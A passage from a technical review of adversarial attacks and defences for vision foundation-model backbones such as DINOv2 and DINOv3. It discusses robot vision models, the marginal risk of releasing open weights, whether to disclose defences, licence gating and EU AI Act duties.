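A weak test can make a defence look much better than it is. JPEG compression, for example, seems to stop half of the PGD attacks but almost none of the SIA attacks. Three-level dithering followed by blur worked best, though it lowered performance on clean images by about four points.

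The informed attack is probably too weak to establish that the system keeps 77.3% accuracy. As the paper describes it, the attack imitates the rounding but leaves out the blur. Blur is a fixed weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attack computed through it should do far more damage than the 67.4% for blur alone suggests. The attack also fails the first check in one of its settings, where even the undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy. That setting doesn't inflate the reported result, which is the worst over all settings, but it shows how easily the search can fail. A developer should treat 77.3% as an upper bound on the system's accuracy at this attack budget and rerun the attack with the blur included.

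Dithering works better with large backbones. In searches of Oxford buildings, dithering with three levels lowered the ViT-S's clean score from 84.5 to 77.1, but the ViT-L's only from 88.9 to 88.6. When the attacker used SIA without knowing about the defence, the ViT-S scored 72.0 and the ViT-L 88.9. PaliGemma lost more clean performance. Its accuracy on open questions fell from 77.1% to 69.2% without an attack, although it rose from 32.7% to 62.2% under SIA.

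### Random shifts and purified features

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) defended a factory inspection system built on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S. The system has no trained head and instead stores patch features from a few photographs of defect-free parts. It flags any patch whose features are far from all the stored ones.

An attack tuned to the backbone's 14-pixel patches may weaken when the image is shifted relative to those patches. The defence therefore scores eight versions of each image, seven of them shifted at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction, and takes the median score at each location. A small network called a purifier also moves disturbed features back towards clean ones. It is trained only on the stored photographs, with noise and attacks added.

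The table gives AUC as a percentage for three sets of industrial images, with four stored photographs and a budget of 8/255. Guessing gives 50%.

| Images | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | Defended, PGD | Defended, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

Without the defence, the attack made the system mistake sound parts for defective ones and vice versa, so it did worse than chance. The defence reversed much of this damage, but the system still did only slightly better than chance on two of the three datasets.

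The purifier contributes most to deciding whether a part is defective. On MVTec-AD under attack, random shifts alone reached 53.7% and the purifier alone reached 78.4%. The shifts are more useful for locating defects, where adding them to the purifier raised the score from 52.8 to 64.4.

Khan and Krawczyk made a serious attempt at an informed attack, which includes the purifier and averages gradients over ten random shifts at each step. On VisA, however, it did slightly less damage than the attack that ignored the defence, so the evaluation fails the fourth check. They argue that performance falls smoothly as the budget grows, as it should if the resistance is genuine. That is reassuring, but AUC was still 67.0% on MVTec-AD at 16/255, their largest budget, so the test didn't reach the point where the defence fails completely. More steps and more shifts per step could lower the results.

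### Adding tokens to a frozen backbone

*Robustness Tokens* (2024) hardens a vision transformer by adding a few extra tokens to its input and adversarially training only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. In a ViT-S, ten tokens would contain 3,840 numbers, fewer than the 7,700 in the running example's head. The image's tokens exchange information with the added ones in every layer, so a few well-chosen values can influence the features of the whole image.

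The paper reports much better resistance to white-box attacks with nearly the same performance on clean images. The method is also easier to test because fixed tokens don't block the gradient or add randomness, so ordinary PGD can run through them. A developer should include the real tokens in that attack. A test without them would measure only the benefit of keeping them secret, which is lost if an attacker extracts the model from a device.

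### Defences for robot models

Retraining a robot model separately for every task takes a lot of resources. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, found that hardening can carry over from one task to another. They adversarially fine-tune a robot model's visual backbone on one task, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add the difference to the backbone of a model for another task. Abdelraheem and colleagues used similar arithmetic to subtract a backdoor.

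Two such updates can be averaged, but the average is shorter when they point in different directions. In one experiment, the updates had an average length of 10.6 and a cosine similarity of only 0.09, so their mean had a length of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues scale the mean back up to 10.6. In a simulator, with adversarial patches in both camera views, this raised success on a group of long tasks from 62.0% to 79.4%. The undefended model succeeded 10.0% of the time.

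They also tested the π0 model on a real robot arm, with 100 trials of each of four tasks. Printed patches reduced average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the borrowed update raised it to 45.8%. Adversarial training on each task itself did only slightly better, at 48.5%.

An attacker who had the defended model did much more damage in the simulator. When the researchers recomputed the patches on that model, task success on the long tasks fell from 79.4% to 46.6%. With task-specific adversarial training, it fell from 85.2% to 43.8%. Protection also depended on which attack the defence was trained against. On another robot model, an update trained against one kind of patch left task success at 2.0% or less under a patch designed to disrupt attention. Updates from a defence that covered attention raised success to 71.8% on one group of tasks and 43.2% on another.

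A robot's joint sensors also measure where its arm is, and an adversarial patch can't alter those readings. Software can use them to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defense that uses this calculation and requires no retraining. It compares the calculated position with the place where the backbone's features look most like a robot. If the two are far apart, the defense looks for the image patches that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the backbone from using them.

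When a real robot tried to pick up a toy duck, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and added the detector's score to the attack's objective. Patches that still disrupted the robot were easy to detect, and those that escaped detection did little more harm than random noise.

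That is the most convincing informed test among the robot defences, though it covers only one model, one type of attack and one group of simulated tasks. The defence's developers acknowledge that it would miss a patch that makes the robot mistake one object for another without disturbing how it sees its own arm, because there would be no mismatch to detect.

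## Deciding whether and how to release a backbone

Publishing the weights of most general-purpose backbones probably adds little risk, because developers would otherwise build on another public backbone with similar weaknesses. The case for withholding weights is stronger when a backbone has no public equivalent, or when the publisher already uses it in its own sensitive products.

### The argument against publishing

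The argument that releasing a backbone raises risk has four premises: many systems use the backbone almost unchanged, its weaknesses carry over to those systems, attackers can tell which backbone a system uses, and attackers would do clearly worse without the weights.

Meta's *Model Card for DINOv3* advises developers to use the backbone unchanged and to fine-tune it only as a last resort. In September 2025, a month after the release, Hugging Face listed about 502,000 downloads of the ViT-L alone. Downloads do not reliably show how many products use the model, because automated builds can fetch the same file many times. Some organisations train their own weights. Orakl Oncology, according to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, pre-trained DINO on images of organoids (small lab-grown tissue structures), so the public weights may be a poor guide to its model.

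A backbone's weaknesses clearly survive when developers keep it frozen or adapt it with LoRA. But full fine-tuning stopped some attacks almost completely, although it failed against others. Developers who follow Meta's advice won't fully fine-tune, so they won't have even this uncertain protection.

Attackers can often identify a backbone from a product's documentation, and a licence can make this easier. Meta's DINOv3 licence of 14 August 2025 required anyone distributing the model or a derivative to display "Built with DINOv3" prominently. The version dated 19 August drops this requirement, but distributors must still include a copy of the licence. Identification is harder when a company runs the model only on its own servers, but an attacker can try several likely backbones.

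Attackers also appear to do worse without the weights. In tests by Inkawhich and colleagues, a DINOv2 model lost about 35 points more accuracy when the attack came from a smaller DINOv2 than when it came from two CLIP models. This gap matters if the product would use DINOv2 either way. The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a developer who needs a backbone on a private server or a device can't use one whose publisher withholds the weights. That developer would probably choose another public backbone, which attackers could also download.

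### What release makes possible

Researchers outside Meta found many of DINOv2's known weaknesses, and they needed the weights to do so. Publishing their results can warn developers but can't fix products already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that open-weight releases are irreversible, so a publisher should run the obvious attacks before release.

Public weights also let one team harden a backbone and others reuse the result, as with the hardened networks in ZePAD. However, attackers can study a shared defence too.

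Many users can't afford to train a comparable backbone. The largest DINOv3 model took 61,440 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, according to its model card. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the final run would cost about $184,000, before data, staff and failed attempts. Some uses also require a local copy. Meta says NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses DINO for Mars exploration robots, which can't send every image to a server on Earth and wait for an answer.

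Open weights reduce dependence on a company's servers and prices, but not on its model. If thousands of products share one backbone, they may also share its weaknesses. A wider choice of public backbones would reduce this shared risk more than withholding one of them.

Withholding a backbone also leaves attackers with plenty of other source models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models of all kinds in July 2026, and attackers often do better with several source models than with one.

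### Measuring the marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step method for assessing it, which the *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) proceedings summarise. The assessor describes the threat, examines the existing risk and the existing defences, and gathers evidence of what release would add. The assessor then judges how hard the added risk would be to defend against and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

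Most work on this subject concerns language models, where the worry is that users will misuse the model itself. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it compared the larger one with existing models on biology troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open models did about as well. With a vision backbone, the main concern here is harm to other people's products, so the baseline has to be how easily attackers can already fool those products.

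A publisher could measure this by building the same set of products on the new backbone, B, and on the best public alternative, A. The set should include frozen, LoRA-adapted and fully fine-tuned versions. The publisher then measures three attack success rates, with the same budget, search method and computing time for each:

- s₁, for products built on B when the attacker has B's weights
- s₂, for the same products when the attacker has only other public models and any access to B that outsiders would have without a release
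- s₃, for products built on A when the attacker has A's weights

If q is the share of developers who would use A if B's weights stayed private, and the rest would use B through a paid interface, the added risk per product is

M = s₁ − [ q · s₃ + (1 − q) · s₂ ]

Suppose the success rates are 90%, 40% and 90%. If nine in ten developers would use A were B not released, release adds 90 − (81 + 4) = 5 percentage points. If only two in ten would, it adds 90 − (18 + 32) = 40 points. Release would instead lower the success rate by 15 points if B were hardened so that attackers succeeded only 70% of the time even with its weights, and nine in ten developers would otherwise use A.

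The attack tests alone therefore aren't enough to decide this. The publisher also has to ask likely users what they would do without the weights, and to consider products that would exist only because of the release. The study by Arakelyan and colleagues doesn't measure s₂, because all the attackers it tested effectively had the backbone.

The problem extends beyond vision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

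Marginal risk can also mislead if publishers compare each new model only with the previous one. Ten releases that each add two points would add 20 points in total, even if each looked harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends first setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk. A backbone's publisher could use the same reference products and attacks for every release and report the total change as well as the latest one.

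### Whether to disclose a defence

Someone who hardens a model also has to decide whether to disclose it. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied this choice using nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and others with published defences. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

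The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' error rates. The defended source was the one with median robustness.

| Targets | Ordinary source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

On average, attacks worked better when the source and target models were both defended or both undefended. Some strong attacks gained much more than average from this match. VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also uses gradients from nearby images, raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points with an undefended source and by 17.2 points with a defended one.

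Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. The table gives the target's error rate under VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower:

| Attacker's source | Ordinary target (%) | Defended target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the Nash game, both sides choose without knowing the other's choice. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and no single cell of this table is one. If the attacker always uses a defended source, the defender does better with an ordinary target. The attacker then gains by switching to an ordinary source, which makes the defended target better again. Both sides therefore have to choose at random. If the defender uses an ordinary model with probability r, the attacker's two options are equally good when

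58.16 r + 30.01 (1 − r) = 34.84 r + 36.41 (1 − r)

This gives r = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%.

In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses a model first and the attacker sees the choice. The defender picks the defended model because it leads to an error rate of 36.41%, compared with 58.16% for an ordinary model. Disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%.

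Disclosing the defence weakened it in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure weakened the defence by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not weaken it on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a defence can improve security, but effects this small are a weak reason for secrecy.

The 0.34 points in the example also depend on mistakes the models make without an attack. The ordinary ImageNet models were wrong on 24.22% of unattacked images and the defended ones on 28.34%. If the table counted only the errors that the attack added, the defended model would be better whichever source the attacker used, and disclosure would do the defender no harm. In this example, secrecy helps only by letting the defender sometimes run the ordinary model, which makes fewer mistakes when there is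 no attack.

A defender who always uses a defended model without disclosing it gains 6.4 points if the attacker wrongly crafts the attack on an ordinary model. But an attacker who can submit two versions of an image, one crafted on an ordinary model and one on a defended model, doesn't have to guess. A developer therefore loses little by telling customers that a system is defended. A publisher of open weights couldn't hide the defense anyway, since anyone can test the weights by attacking them.

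These results don't settle whether to publish the weights. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the target's weights are secret, and they measure the loss from revealing one yes-or-no fact about it. Publishing a backbone gives attackers most of the weights of every product that uses it frozen, which could cause a loss far larger than 0.34 points. In their games, every gain for one side is also a loss for the other, so the results leave out benefits such as outside testing.

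### Open licence, gated download or paid interface

A publisher can control access in several ways, but control over a downloaded file is mostly legal:

| Way of release | Can an attacker compute gradients privately? | Can the publisher withdraw access? | Does it work without a connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence (DINOv2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gated download (DINOv3) | Yes, after obtaining a copy | Only for future downloads | Yes |
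| Paid interface | Only on other models | Yes | No |

DINOv2's Apache licence suits a publisher who wants the widest use and testing. The DINOv3 licence also permits free commercial use, modification and redistribution, but it prohibits activities covered by US arms-export rules and uses that trade controls forbid, "including those related to" military purposes, nuclear industries and espionage. The wording leaves it unclear whether the licence bans all work in the nuclear industry or only work that trade controls already forbid.

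The licence's ban on reverse engineering also covers attempts to "discover the underlying components". An ordinary attack test probably doesn't break this rule, because computing gradients uses the weights as Meta supplies them, but a cautious tester might want confirmation. A publisher who wants outside testing should explicitly permit it. Meta also excludes liability and requires users to cover it against claims arising from their use. These terms are meant to leave the product's developer with the cost if an attacker fools a product built on DINOv3.

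The *Hub documentation* for Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, says that models are ungated by default, and that users who request a gated model are normally approved automatically once they share personal information. Publishers can instead review requests by hand. They can also withdraw a user's access later, as Hugging Face notes, but that doesn't delete the copy the user already has.

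A right to redistribute weakens the gate further. The image-model library timm offers its own copy of DINOv3's ViT-H+ on Hugging Face, where the *vit_huge_plus_patch16_dinov3.lvd1689m* page lists the 3.36-gigabyte weights file with the licence attached and no access form. Gates can also keep out legitimate users. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart reports that a request to use Meta's gated SAM 3 segmentation models for academic robotics research was rejected. The post doesn't include a reason for the refusal.

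Of the three options, only a paid interface keeps the weights from attackers. The publisher can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and replace a weak model. But users have to send their images to another company, and outside researchers can't run a white-box test without special permission. If the interface returns raw features, attackers can also use each answer as a training example for a copy. Returning only the final labels reveals less but removes most of the reason for using a general backbone.

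Because a public release of the weights can't be undone, a publisher who is unsure can start by offering the model through an interface and decide later whether to release them.

The publisher can also offer a hardened variant alongside the ordinary weights. Attackers could use it to craft attacks on other hardened systems, but dozens of hardened classifiers are already public. On ImageNet, the VNI-FGSM attack caused a 36% error rate on defended targets and 58% on ordinary ones when it was crafted on a model of the same kind as the target. A hardened variant is therefore likely to help the developers who use it more than it helps attackers. The publisher should state how much ordinary accuracy the variant loses and whether its protection survives an attack through a newly trained head, since hardening DINO mostly failed to protect against such attacks.

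### What EU law requires in 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models probably don't apply to a backbone that only outputs features. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

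Training DINOv3's largest model took about 0.9 × 10²³ operations, close to the computing threshold, if its chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. But the model can't generate any of those outputs. The Commission allows an exception for a model that misses the criterion but still performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. DINOv3 arguably does this, although it usually needs a separate head for each task. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

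If a backbone did count as general-purpose, its publisher would have to provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A publisher outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The copyright and training-data duties still apply to open-source models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine publishers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

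How a publisher controls access can affect this exemption. DINOv2's Apache licence grants the required rights to use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission also accepts proportionate safety limits and user checks that don't discriminate unfairly, so DINOv3's terms might qualify, depending partly on how broadly its use limits apply. However, the Commission's guidelines treat requiring personal data for access like a form of payment, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A publisher could therefore lose the exemption by using an access form to collect marketing contacts.

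The heavier duties fall on developers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and industrial products. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to have suitable protection against adversarial examples and tampered pre-trained components. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Only one of the technical standards for these rules had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, so developers have no finished EU standard for how much resistance to attack is enough.

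### What the model card should report

Developers of such products need attack results that many model cards don't provide. The DINOv3 card compares accuracy across world regions and income groups but reports no attack tests. A publisher could add these results at little cost compared with training the model:

- Accuracy with a frozen backbone and a published head, before and after a many-step white-box attack at 1/255 and 8/255
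- The same attack through the finished model after LoRA and full fine-tuning, along with attacks computed only on the public backbone
- Transfer from other public backbones, with random noise of the same size for comparison
- The attack code, the exact weights and a checksum

Publishing these figures gives attackers little new information, because anyone with the weights can run the same tests. The figures would give developers a starting point for testing their own head and images.
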